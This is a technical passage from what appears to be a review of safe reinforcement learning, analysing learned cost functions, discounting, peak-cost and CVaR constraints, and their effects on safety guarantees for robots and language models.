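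The sums match only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the clean run totals 0.04, although nothing went wrong. Some inferred costs are also negative, whereas a cost is normally zero or more. Every stopped run totals 1, whether the supervisor prevented a scratch or a fatal crash. Gelo and colleagues list graded feedback on severity as future work.

The experiments used simulated highway driving and a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard, with 5,000 recorded runs for each. Violations fell roughly fivefold. Reward on the highway task did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained without a safety constraint (p = 0.35), but each method had only a few training runs, so the test could easily fail to detect a moderate loss.

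They also trained a classifier on the same highway data. From a single state and action, it estimates whether the run ended in a violation and whether the violation happens at that step. The policies trained on the inferred costs had fewer violations. In maps of predicted cost on the highway, the classifier predicted danger only just before a violation, while predictions based on the inferred costs rose gradually as the car approached other traffic. The network that infers the costs has the advantage of a form of memory, because it reads the whole run so far.

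Supervisors make mistakes, so Gelo and colleagues also corrupted the labels by moving the stopping point up to 15 steps or reversing the labels of 20% of the runs. Violations increased less with the inferred costs than with the classifier or the original stop signals.

They acknowledge that the method finds statistical associations rather than causes. If drivers tend to brake hard shortly before a supervisor intervenes, the method may assign a cost to braking even though it was the right response. The supervisor in these experiments was a program that stopped the highway runs whenever the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and stopped the arm whenever it entered the sphere. As in Singh and Easwaran's tasks, someone had written the unsafe set in one line, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judgements that no rule captures.

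### Learned hazard classifiers

A classifier is useful even when the simulator reports every cost, because an agent that plans ahead has to judge states before it reaches them, and the simulator reports a state's cost only on arrival. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network for this purpose. Their agent, ITES, has a high-level policy that proposes intermediate goals and a low-level policy that moves towards them. The classifier estimates the probability that a proposed goal is safe, and also judges the states that a learned dynamics model predicts along the way.

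The classifier learns from states the agent has visited and the costs the simulator assigned to them. Safe states are far more common than unsafe ones, so Gorbov and colleagues balance the two in the training data. They tested the classifier in a maze where a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step too close to a wall. After an initial 30,000 random steps, the classifier recognized only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states. It needed about 500,000 steps to become competent, as measured by a score that combines missed hazards and false alarms. These steps only take time in a simulator, but a real robot would have to enter a hazardous state to collect each unsafe example.

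The trained robot reached its goal in 88% of runs, with a mean cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. None of the six methods with a single-level policy reached the goal in more than 38% of runs. The two-level design probably explains most of that difference, because a two-level agent with a Lagrange multiplier in place of the classifier succeeded about as often. The classifier's contribution was to lower costs, and Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES reduced cost violations by 42%.

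They also state that ITES met its budget consistently across training runs, but their figures for the maze don't fit this claim. The mean of 15.2 has a reported spread of 17.3. If the spread is a standard deviation over the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with that mean can't vary so much.

A classifier trained on a simulator's costs can at best reproduce the simulator's rule. Its score here was also measured on data from a random policy, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in the parts of the maze that only a trained robot reaches.

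### Costs for text

Replacing a list of unsafe states with a short rule is hardest for language. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. The harmful texts have no simple boundary, unlike the states near a wall. For example, a list of forbidden words would block a leaflet on preventing poisoning but allow poisoning instructions that avoid those words.

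In text generation, the state already contains the whole conversation, so a safety specification can refer to any property of the word sequence without added memory. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* gives each token a cost and limits the expected discounted sum of these costs, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

Learned cost models for text go back to *Safe RLHF*, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Their method separates helpfulness from harm, with a reward r(x, y) and a cost c(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the objective as

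maximize E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

This is a budget on average cost, with one cost assigned to each complete answer rather than to each token. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* also reuses a released cost model to train a small language model, so errors in a cost model can spread beyond the project that produced it.

A successor, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), compares its own cost model with the earlier one on 1,000 answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe:

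| | Safe RLHF cost model | New cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 534 of 534 | 526 of 534 |
| Safe answers flagged | 422 of 466 | 22 of 466 |

The earlier model caught every unsafe answer, but it also flagged 91% of the safe ones as unsafe. It classified 57.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.4% for a program that calls every answer unsafe. The new model classified 97% correctly and missed eight unsafe answers.

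The people who built the new model ran this comparison, so an outside replication would be useful. The counts also depend on the threshold α, the cost above which an answer counts as unsafe. A model can rank answers well and still flag too many because α is too low, in which case raising it would solve much of the problem. Comparing the two models at several values of α would show whether this is the case.

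### Testing the cost function

Errors in a cost function carry over into the violation probability. Let p be the true share of unsafe runs, and call a run flagged if its unsafe value exceeds α. Then

flagged share = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are unsafe, and the two cost models have the same error rates as on the 1,000 labelled answers. The Safe RLHF model would flag about 91% of the answers and the new model about 5.7%. Even with the new model, a tester could not certify ε = 0.01 for this system, because false alarms alone would exceed the limit.

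False alarms make a system look worse than it is, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Missed violations are dangerous, because a test that uses only the cost function can't reveal them. The probability that matters obeys

P(run is unsafe) ≤ P(V_unsafe > α) + P(run is unsafe and V_unsafe ≤ α)

A quantitative specification limits only the first term on the right. To estimate the second, reviewers have to judge passing runs without knowing their costs. If they examine 300 randomly chosen passing runs and find nothing unsafe, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of passing runs are unsafe. A policy certified at ε = 0.01 would then be unsafe in at most about 2% of runs, provided the reviewers missed nothing.

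The runs should come from the policy to be deployed. Training favours any behaviour that earns reward at no cost, including harmful behaviour that the cost function omits, so a trained policy may find gaps that random runs or old recordings never reach. The checks described so far should therefore be treated with caution. PROCO's 100 unsafe samples are old recordings, and the language model may revise its function after failing on them, so they are not an independent test. Gelo and colleagues evaluated new runs of their trained policies, but they judged those runs with the same rule that had produced the training labels. The comparison of cost models for text used human labels on a fixed set of answers.

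The same kind of test could settle the dispute over whether to use costs or sets. One team would describe the unsafe states with a rule, and another would write or train a cost function for the same system. Reviewers who had seen neither would then label runs of policies trained on each as safe or unsafe. If the rule missed no more unsafe runs than the cost function did, the size of the state space would be no reason to prefer costs. If it missed many more, the result would support Singh and Easwaran's claim in a way that their three simulated hazards couldn't.

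## What summing and discounting do to a safety value

Even a good cost function only assigns a cost to each step of a run. The unsafe value adds these costs into one number, usually discounting the later ones. Both the summing and the discounting affect which runs count as safe.

### Many small costs or one large one

Suppose a delivery robot's cost measures how hard it hits things, and costs are not discounted. On run A, the robot brushes against shelves on 30 time steps, at a cost of 1 each. On run B, it hits a person once, at a cost of 20, and touches nothing else.

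| | Total cost | Largest cost of any step |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 30 | 1 |
| Run B | 20 | 20 |

A threshold of 25 on the total rejects run A and accepts run B. A threshold of 10 on the largest cost, called the peak cost, does the opposite.

A designer who wants to keep the sum can weight severe steps more heavily. If the simulator squares every cost, run A totals 30 and run B totals 400, so the sum now ranks them in the same order as the peak. Vignola and colleagues used a cost of this kind for their race car.

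Peak cost has the opposite weakness because it ignores duration. A run with 1,000 light touches has the same peak as a run with one, and once the robot has hit something hard, further collisions of the same force don't raise the peak. The total is the better measure for battery charge or joint wear.

### Limiting the peak

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for peak cost because a single large violation can be catastrophic however small the total is. They estimate the peak with a recursion. If V(s) is the value of state s under the policy, then

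V(s) = (1 − γ) c(s) + γ max{ c(s), E[ V(s′) ] }

where the average is over the next state s′. For runs of fixed length they allow γ = 1, which leaves V(s) = max{ c(s), E[ V(s′) ] }. If a run has costs of 1, 3 and 2 and nothing is random, working backwards gives 2, then max{3, 2} = 3, then max{1, 3} = 3, which is the peak.

When the next state is random, the recursion averages before it takes the maximum. Suppose the current state has a cost of 1 and the next has a cost of either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The recursion averages the next cost to 1 and gives max{1, 1} = 1. The true peak is 2 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half, so the average peak is 1.5. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that their constraint matches a limit on the true peak in the deterministic case.

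Their example shows how large the difference can be. In its only non-terminal state, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on the peak is 0.4. A policy that stops with probability 0.2 at every step has a value of exactly 0.4, so it passes. Yet 80% of its runs continue at least once and have a peak of 0.5, over the limit.

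They use the example to prove that training with a penalty on cost can fail when the limit is on peak cost. The best policy within the limit stops with probability 0.2 and has an average discounted reward of 25.7. Always continuing has a reward of 80 but exceeds the limit by 0.1, while always stopping has a reward of 4 and stays 0.4 below the limit. With a penalty of 152 per unit of peak cost above the limit, and an equal credit per unit below it, always continuing scores 80 − 152 × 0.1 = 64.8 and always stopping scores 4 + 152 × 0.4 = 64.8. The policy that stops with probability 0.2 still scores 25.7, and no other penalty makes it the best choice. With an ordinary limit on average cost, the right penalty makes the best policy within the limit score at least as well as every alternative.

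The gap depends on the agent making a new random choice at every step. If it instead made one random choice before the run, with a 0.8 chance of choosing to continue at every step, its average peak would still be 0.4 and its reward would be 64.8. Continuing a second time doesn't raise the peak, so an agent that has continued once has no reason to stop.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues train the policy to reduce the larger of two numbers, its expected loss divided by a large constant and its excess over the peak limit, instead of using a penalty weight. They also vary gravity at random during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world.

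In the first test, a cart has to balance a pole while staying within 1 unit of the centre. The cost is the distance from the centre once it exceeds 1, or 10 if the run ends before step 450. The limit on the peak cost is 2, so the cart can go twice as far out as the stated safe distance. When gravity varied four times as much as in training, the new method still had a peak cost of zero, while a policy trained with a penalty on cost exceeded the limit. In the second test, a simulated running robot incurs a cost when the torque at any joint is too high. The new method stayed within the limit under varying gravity and earned the most reward, though it had earned less during training.

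The policy trained with a penalty had a limit on cumulative cost and trained under constant gravity. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained a policy with their own rule under constant gravity, and on the cart task it still met the peak limit when gravity varied. Meeting the limit on that task therefore didn't require varying gravity during training, although the policy trained with varying gravity had a lower peak cost. The advantage over the policy trained with a penalty could come from measuring the peak, from the new rule, or from both. For the running robot, they also tested an older method that uses a penalty to limit peak cost. All the methods, including this one, were safe during training.

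A peak can also be written as a sum, which lets algorithms for cumulative cost handle it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, who train simulated robot hands, store the largest cost so far, M_t, in the state and charge only the increase:

increase at step t = max{ c_t − M_t, 0 }

With costs of 2, 5, 3 and 6, the highest cost so far starts at 0 and increases by 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the peak of 6. The sum equals the peak only without discounting.

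Limiting the expected peak cost is stricter than the requirement Zhou and colleagues start from, which limits the expected cost of each step separately. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a cost of 1, every step has an expected cost of 0.01, but the expected peak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. They limit both the total and the peak, and note that a policy can satisfy one limit without satisfying the other. Using both seems sensible for a robot that can wear out its joints and also crush an object.

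### The same violation later in the run

The delivery robot with a cost of 10 per step in the hazard, γ = 0.99 and α = 20 failed when it spent steps 30 to 32 in the hazard, because its unsafe value was 21.97. If the same excursion happens at steps 50 to 52, the value is

10 × 0.99^50 + 10 × 0.99^51 + 10 × 0.99^52 = 6.05 + 5.99 + 5.93 = 17.97

and the run passes. A person standing in the hazard faces the same danger in both cases.

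Any three-step excursion that starts at step 40 or later passes, so training can produce a policy that delays excursions. If the robot reaches a hazard at step 30 and needs three steps to cross it, waiting for ten steps makes the crossing acceptable. Waiting slightly reduces the robot's reward without making anyone safer.

On an endless run, a robot that enters the hazard at step k and never leaves has an unsafe value of

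10 × 0.99^k / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 × 0.99^k

At k = 390 this is 19.85, so the robot can stay in the hazard forever and still pass. A humanoid robot that makes 50 decisions per second reaches step 390 after 7.8 seconds.

Discounting works like interest on unspent budget. Let z_t be the remaining budget in terms of costs at step t, so that z_0 = α. Then

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

With γ = 0.99, an unused budget grows by about 1% per step. The original budget of 20 grows to about 1,008 by step 390, which is enough to cover the discounted cost of 1,000 for staying in the hazard forever from then on.

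Switching to peak cost doesn't solve this if the recursion still uses γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, an episode whose only cost is 20 at step 69 has a starting value of 20 × 0.99^69, or about 10.

### Reasons for discounting

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. If no step costs more than c_max, the unsafe value can't exceed c_max / (1 − γ). Without discounting, even a tiny cost that recurs forever adds up to more than any threshold.

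Discounting also makes learning stable. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually start with arbitrary estimates and improve them by repeatedly applying a recursion. With γ below 1, each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates approach a single answer. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the undiscounted recursion for the worst moment of an endless run lacks this property, and that γ was added to make learning possible.

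A state with zero cost that always leads back to itself has a peak cost of 0, but every non-negative number satisfies its undiscounted recursion, V = max{0, V}. An initial estimate of 7 therefore never changes. With γ = 0.99, the recursion becomes V = 0.99 × max{0, V}, so the estimate falls by 1% at each update and approaches 0.

Rao and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average and has a 2% chance of reaching step 390. The discounted sum is then the average undiscounted cost of a run that can end after any step. This is a reasonable model of a machine that stops at random, but choosing γ = 0.99 doesn't change how likely a delivery is to continue.

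Random stopping justifies using a discounted average but not applying a threshold to the discounted sum. The robot that enters the hazard at step 390 and stays there is an example. If its runs end at random, 1.9% of them last long enough for a third step in the hazard, which brings their actual cost to 30. The robot would therefore fail a specification with α = 20 and ε = 0.01. Yet its discounted unsafe value is 19.85, so a tester who uses that value finds no violations.

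Rao and colleagues use γ mainly as an aid to computation, and define the safe states by letting γ approach 1. At a fixed γ the result can be wrong. Their recursion tracks a safety margin g, which is negative in a failure state:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[ V(s′) ] }

If the margin is 5 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1, the value n steps before the failure is 5 − 6 × 0.99^n. This is positive 19 or more steps before the failure, so the recursion classifies those states as safe even though failure is certain.

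### Failure probabilities

When a safety limit applies to a probability, discounting underestimates that probability. If a robot is certain to fail at step 200, its probability of failure is 1, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted value is 0.99^200, or about 0.13. The discounted value still lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for a probability.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore discount reward but not the probability of failure. They also show that learning can become unstable when an algorithm must choose one fixed action per state under a limit on that probability.

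In their example, an agent can go left, towards a failure state, or right, towards a second state. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to the start with probability 0.7. Each step has a reward of −1, so the agent prefers to go left, where runs end sooner. The probability of failure must be at most 0.85.

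If the agent always goes right, it fails with probability 0.59. Starting from this policy, the algorithm estimates the risk of going left by assuming that the agent goes left once and then goes right again. The estimate is 0.82, which is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to left. But an agent that always goes left fails with probability 0.89, so the algorithm switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

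Discounting would stop the cycle by understating the probability of failure. If a failure at step t were weighted by 0.95^t, always going left would have a value of 0.82, and the algorithm would settle on it even though its true failure probability is above the limit.

Lee and colleagues keep the undiscounted probability but make the constraint cumulative, so an action stays rejected once the algorithm has rejected it. In this example, the algorithm therefore settles on going right. Early estimates are often wrong, however, and could permanently rule out a good action. Their full method therefore requires a model of the environment and builds the constraints by looking one step ahead, then two, then three, rather than adding one after each round of learning.

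### Correcting a chance constraint for the discount

Mestres and colleagues work out how much a discount weakens a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set. They write δ for the allowed violation probability ε and T + 1 for the number of steps H. Let u_t be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Their constraint gives each step an allowance of ε/H:

E[ Σ γ^t u_t ] ≤ (ε/H) × Σ γ^t

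With γ = 1, this keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below ε. With γ below 1, an unsafe step at the end of the run has a weight of only γ^(H−1). The constraint then guarantees only

P(any unsafe step) ≤ ε κ, where κ = (1 − γ^H) / ( H (1 − γ) γ^(H−1) )

The drone in the experiments makes 100 decisions per second for 10 seconds, so H = 1,000. With γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300. The drone's limit is ε = 0.05, which gives a bound of about 115 on the probability. For the humanoid, with H = 500 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 30 and the bound is about 3. Neither bound restricts the probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

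Without the correction, the drone could spend the last 76 steps of every run, or three quarters of a second, too close to an obstacle and still satisfy the constraint. Those unsafe steps add slightly less to the discounted count than the roughly 0.005 that the constraint allows.

For exact satisfaction, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance by κ. In place of ε/H, each step gets

ε γ^(H−1) (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^H)

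For the drone, this lowers the allowance from 0.00005 to about 0.00000002 per step. Adding up the discounted allowances over the run gives a simpler form of the same condition:

E[ Σ γ^t u_t ] ≤ ε γ^(H−1)

The right-hand side is what the sum would be if a share ε of runs each had one unsafe step, at the last moment. The correction has to allow for this case because we can't tell from the discounted sum when violations happen. This makes the correction extremely strict about early violations. If each of the drone's violations were a single unsafe step at the start of a flight, only about two flights in a million could have one.

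Mestres and colleagues say that discounting can cause a violation of order εT(1 − γ), which is about 0.5 for the drone. This expression is accurate only when γ is very close to 1, because it omits a factor of 1/γ^T, which is about 23,000 for the drone. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured, and they trained with γ = 0.99 because it worked better in practice.

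Their training procedure may explain part of this difference. It estimates the constraint from segments of 24 or 32 steps, which can start anywhere in a run, and discounts from where each sum begins, not from the start of the run. A violation near the end of a flight therefore counts for much more in training than in the formula. The estimate also ignores costs that an action causes after its segment ends.

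### Alternatives to a discount on cost

If runs have a fixed length, the simplest remedy is to set γ = 1 for costs, as Ray and colleagues do. Three steps in the hazard then have a value of 30 no matter when they happen. During training, the policy may need the number of remaining steps as an input, because the same state has less future cost near the end of a run. A fixed horizon also leaves out any cost after step H. If a robot enters the hazard at step 998 of a 1,000-step run, it has a cost of 20 and passes, even if it would never have left the hazard.

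Testing a finished policy involves no learning, so the tester doesn't need to discount costs to keep learning stable. If the test runs have a fixed length, the total cost is also finite without a discount. The tester can therefore add undiscounted costs even if the engineers trained the policy with a discount. Singh and Easwaran's specification works just as well with γ = 1.

For runs without a natural end, a separate discount factor for costs reduces the problem. With a cost discount of 0.999, the excursion at steps 50 to 52 has a value of 28.5 and fails, and κ for the drone falls from about 2,300 to 1.7. But the robot that never leaves the hazard still passes if it enters after about step 6,200. Learning can also be slower, because each update is guaranteed to remove only 0.1% of the largest error instead of 1%. A separate cost discount doesn't help if it is set to the same value as the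 reward discount. Mestres and colleagues list separate discount factors for reward and cost for the CPO policy in their comparison, and both are 0.99.

The recursion that tracks the remaining budget does not discount the violation probability. The tracker must also subtract undiscounted costs, because discounting would inflate the remaining budget at each step. Only training requires the tracker, since a test needs only the total cost at the end of each run.

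Undiscounted costs over a fixed horizon therefore seem the best default for a specification about individual runs. For long or endless tasks, it is more useful to train with a separate discount close to 1 and then test without discounting.

### Choosing and rescaling the threshold

A practical way to choose α is to write down a few runs that should just pass and a few that should just fail, compute their unsafe values, and put α between them. This also shows whether a suitable α exists. Suppose two steps in the hazard should be acceptable and three should not:

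| Start of the excursion | Two steps, γ = 0.99 | Three steps, γ = 0.99 | Two steps, γ = 1 | Three steps, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 19.9 | 29.7 | 20 | 30 |
| Step 50 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 20 | 30 |

With γ = 1, any α of at least 20 and below 30 accepts the early two-step excursion and rejects the late three-step one. With γ = 0.99, α would have to be at least 19.9 to accept the first and below 18.0 to reject the second, which is impossible, so the user has to change γ rather than α.

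The threshold usually needs to change when the cost units, the discount factor γ or the horizon H change. The discount weights sum to S = (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ), or S = H when γ = 1.

| Change | New threshold | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Every cost multiplied by k | kα | The result for every run |
| New γ | α × new S / old S | The result for runs with the same cost at every step |
| H doubled with γ = 1, for harm that builds up steadily | 2α | The allowed average cost per step |
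| H doubled with γ = 1, for harm from a single incident | α | The largest acceptable incident |
| Twice as many decisions per second | α, with half the cost per step, √γ in place of γ, and H doubled | The result for almost every run |

Only a change of units can be converted exactly for every run. Changing γ also changes how much late costs count relative to early ones, and multiplying α by a constant cannot undo this.

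The same conversion applies to a budget on average cost. The usual budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, S falls from 1,000 to about 100, so the equivalent budget is 2.5. An engineer who discounts the costs but keeps the budget at 25 allows a robot to be unsafe on a quarter of its steps.

With γ = 0.99, lengthening the run from 500 to 1,000 steps raises the delivery robot's highest possible unsafe value only from 993 to 1,000. Longer tests would therefore reveal almost nothing about behaviour late in a run unless the tester also removed the discount.

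Without a discount, H has a large effect, and rescaling α alone may not keep the violation probability the same. Suppose every step has an independent 1% chance of a cost of 1. Over 1,000 steps the average total is 10, and about 5% of runs exceed a threshold of 15. Over 2,000 steps the average total is 20, but only about 1.3% of runs exceed a threshold of 30, because random variation in the total grows more slowly than its average. A tester who changes the horizon therefore has to estimate ε again, even if the policy and the allowed cost per step stay the same.

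## Which summary of the cost distribution to bound

Once a designer has chosen the costs, the discount factor and the horizon, each policy has a distribution of cumulative cost over its runs. A safety requirement usually limits one number calculated from this distribution, and the choice of number can determine which of two policies counts as safer.

Take three policies and a threshold of α = 20, with Safety Gym's cost of 1 for each unsafe step in an undiscounted run of 1,000 steps:

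- Every run of policy A costs 15.
- Policy B costs 0 on 99% of runs and 1,000 on the other 1%, so on one run in a hundred the robot is unsafe from start to finish.
- Policy C costs 0 on 90% of runs and 25 on the other 10%.

| Measure | A | B | C | Safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | C, B, A |
| Probability of exceeding α | 0 | 1% | 10% | A, B, C |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 15 | 200 | 25 | A, C, B |
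| Probability of any cost | 100% | 1% | 10% | B, C, A |

No two measures give the same order, and each policy comes last on at least one of them.

### The average of the worst runs

A limit on the probability of exceeding α ignores how bad the violations are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) answers this complaint by averaging the cost over a stated worst fraction q of runs:

CVaR_q = (1/q) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − q to 1

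Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the smallest cost that a share u of runs stay at or below. A tester can estimate CVaR by sorting test runs by cost and averaging the costs of the worst ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs of policy B have a cost of 1,000, the worst 5% consists of those 10 runs and 40 runs with zero cost, so their average cost is 200.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also defines CVaR as the average cost of all runs at or above the (1 − q)-quantile. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions but not for policy B. B's 95% quantile is 0, so every run is at or above it, and the second definition gives the ordinary average, 10. Many policies have zero cost on most runs, so the tester should use the integral or the sorted list.

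The fraction q matters as much as the limit. At q = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. Policy B has a CVaR of 1,000 at q = 1% and 200 at q = 5%, but only 20 at q = 50%. Policy B would therefore meet a limit of 20 on the average cost of the worst half of runs.

### Training for a low CVaR

Keswani and colleagues train policies under a CVaR limit with an algorithm called SL-SAC. It works as follows:

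1. A neural network learns the quantiles of the discounted cost still to come after each state and action. For the 95% quantile, training penalizes an estimate that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles near the level that only 5% of outcomes exceed.
2. The algorithm averages 32 quantiles drawn at random from the worst fraction q to estimate CVaR.
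3. It trains the policy to maximize expected reward minus λ times this estimate, with a bonus for varied actions.
4. It adjusts the multiplier λ as ordinary Lagrangian training does, but compares the limit with the CVaR of the costs recorded on recent runs instead of their average.

Suppose eight of the last ten runs cost 0, two cost 100, and the limit is 25. The average is 20, so an algorithm that limits the average would lower the penalty weight λ. The worst half averages 40, so SL-SAC would raise λ. An earlier CVaR method, WCSAC, adjusts λ using a network's estimate of the CVaR instead of the costs of recent runs. If that estimate is too low early in training, the penalty stays too weak.

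Recorded costs, like a count of violations, give a weak signal when bad runs are rare. A window of 100 runs of policy B contains no costly run about 37% of the time, and the CVaR computed from that window is then 0 for any q.

The network's CVaR estimate becomes less reliable as q shrinks. If the root-mean-square error of its quantiles is e, the CVaR estimate is off by at most e/√q, which is 1.4e for the worst half of runs but 10e for the worst 1%. Keswani and colleagues add no safety margin for this error, because calculating it would require the true distribution. They argue that the error is small because the training loss becomes low. But that loss compares the network's predictions with targets built from its own predictions, so it can be low even if the predictions and targets are both wrong.

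The network and the multiplier are also mismatched, because the network discounts costs with γ = 0.99 and doesn't account for the cost already accumulated in the run, while the multiplier uses undiscounted totals for whole runs.

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, training five times on each and evaluating each policy on 30 runs. They compared it with WCSAC and four methods that limit average cost:

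| Task | Mean cost, SL-SAC | Lowest mean cost among the other five | Reward, SL-SAC | Best reward among the others with mean cost within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3,104 | 2,846 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2,828 | 2,814 |
| Walker, speed limit | 5.1 | 13.9 | 3,004 | 2,873 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 2.4 | 5.8 | 13 | 21 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5,184 | 5,428 |
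| Hopper, speed limit | 12.5 | 15.4 | 1,293 | 1,040 |
| Car, circle | 8.9 | 11.3 | 18 | 28 |
| Car, goal | 10.1 | 6.8 | 22 | 24 |
| Point robot, circle | 19.2 | 3.9 | 47 | 70 |
| Point robot, goal | 16.9 | 3.2 | 11 | 16 |

SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including a tie on HalfCheetah, and the highest reward within the cost limit of 25 on four. However, the paper reports neither the CVaR of the trained policies nor how many runs exceeded the limit, so the results don't show how well the method controls the worst runs. The hopper's mean cost of 12.5 has a reported spread of 23.4, which is too large for values that all lie between 0 and 25, so some policies or runs must have exceeded the limit.

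The experiments also used q = 50%, which is a mild form of CVaR. With non-negative costs, the worst half of runs can't average more than twice the overall mean, so a CVaR limit of 25 at this setting is no stricter than a limit of 12.5 on the average cost. Keswani and colleagues also derive a bound on the share of runs over the threshold, which is 0.5/e, or about 18%, if the costs above the median follow an exponential distribution.

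In a separate test, q varied between 20% and 100%. Smaller values lowered the average cost during training, and reward remained competitive. With q = 100%, the cost was often near or above the limit. This test is better evidence for CVaR than the comparison with other methods, where SL-SAC's change to how the agent estimates reward could also affect the results.

In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, each collision or departure from the road cost 1 and the limit was 0.1. SL-SAC had a lower average cost than the other methods, but none of them met the limit.

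### Which requirements imply which

A limit on one measure sometimes guarantees a limit on another. If costs are never negative, the runs that exceed α contribute at least α × P(V_unsafe > α) to the average, and the other runs can't reduce it. Therefore

P(V_unsafe > α) ≤ E[V_unsafe] / α

This is Markov's inequality. Keeping the average cost at or below αε guarantees a violation probability of at most ε. With α = 20 and ε = 0.01, the budget is only 0.2. The inequality is fairly accurate for policy C, where the bound is 12.5% and the actual probability is 10%. For policy B the bound is 50% and the actual probability is 1%, and for policy A they are 75% and 0.

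CVaR lies between the two requirements:

E[V_unsafe] ≤ αε ⇒ CVaR_ε ≤ α ⇒ P(V_unsafe > α) ≤ ε

The first implication holds because the worst fraction ε of runs can't contribute more than the whole average, so ε × CVaR_ε ≤ E[V_unsafe]. The second holds because if more than a fraction ε of runs exceeded α, all of the worst fraction ε would exceed α, and so would their average.

Neither implication works in reverse. Policy A has an average of 15 and meets a CVaR limit of 20 at every q, and policy B has a violation probability of 1% but a CVaR of 1,000 at q = 1%. A limit on the violation probability bounds the average only if the cost of a run has a known maximum. With a maximum of 1,000, α = 20 and ε = 0.01, the average can be as high as 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.8.

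For a requirement that no step be unsafe, the corresponding tool is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one event is at most the sum of their probabilities. If u_t is 1 when step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, then

P(any unsafe step) ≤ Σ P(u_t = 1) = E[ Σ u_t ]

If runs have at most ε unsafe steps on average, at most a fraction ε of runs have any unsafe steps. For example, if each of a run's 1,000 steps has a 0.00001 probability of being unsafe, the probability that the run has any unsafe steps is at most 1%, whether or not the steps are independent.

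The union bound overstates the true probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in runs that have at least one. That factor is 25 for policy C and 1,000 for policy B. The bound is therefore close when violations are brief and isolated, but loose when the robot tends to stay in a hazard after entering it.

### Relations among the survey's seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues use the union bound in a wider comparison of the seven formulations in their survey. They consider one formulation to be at least as general as another if, for any limits in the other, it has limits that accept exactly the same policies. Two formulations cover four of the remaining five:

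| Requirement | How Wachi and colleagues rewrite it |
|---|---|
| Average total cost within a budget | A limit on the average cost of each step |
| Average number of visits to unsafe states within a budget | A limit on average total cost, with a cost of 1 per visit |
| Total cost within a budget on every run | A limit on the cost of each step on every run, which may change over time |
| Cost of each step within a fixed limit on every run | The same, with a limit that stays constant |
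| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state at most ε | No exact equivalent; an average of at most ε undiscounted visits is a stricter substitute |

A limit on total cost becomes a limit on each step if no step may cost more than the remaining budget. As before, this works only if costs are never negative.

During a single run, the agent can track how much of its budget is left. For an average budget, Wachi and colleagues use the average remaining budget as the limit, which differs from one policy to another. Suppose a run has two steps and an undiscounted average budget of 1. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at the first step only, and another at the second step only. Any fixed limits that both policies satisfy must be at least 1 at each step, so a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both steps also satisfies them, even though it exceeds the budget. The step-by-step formulation is therefore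 more general only if its limits can vary with the policy.

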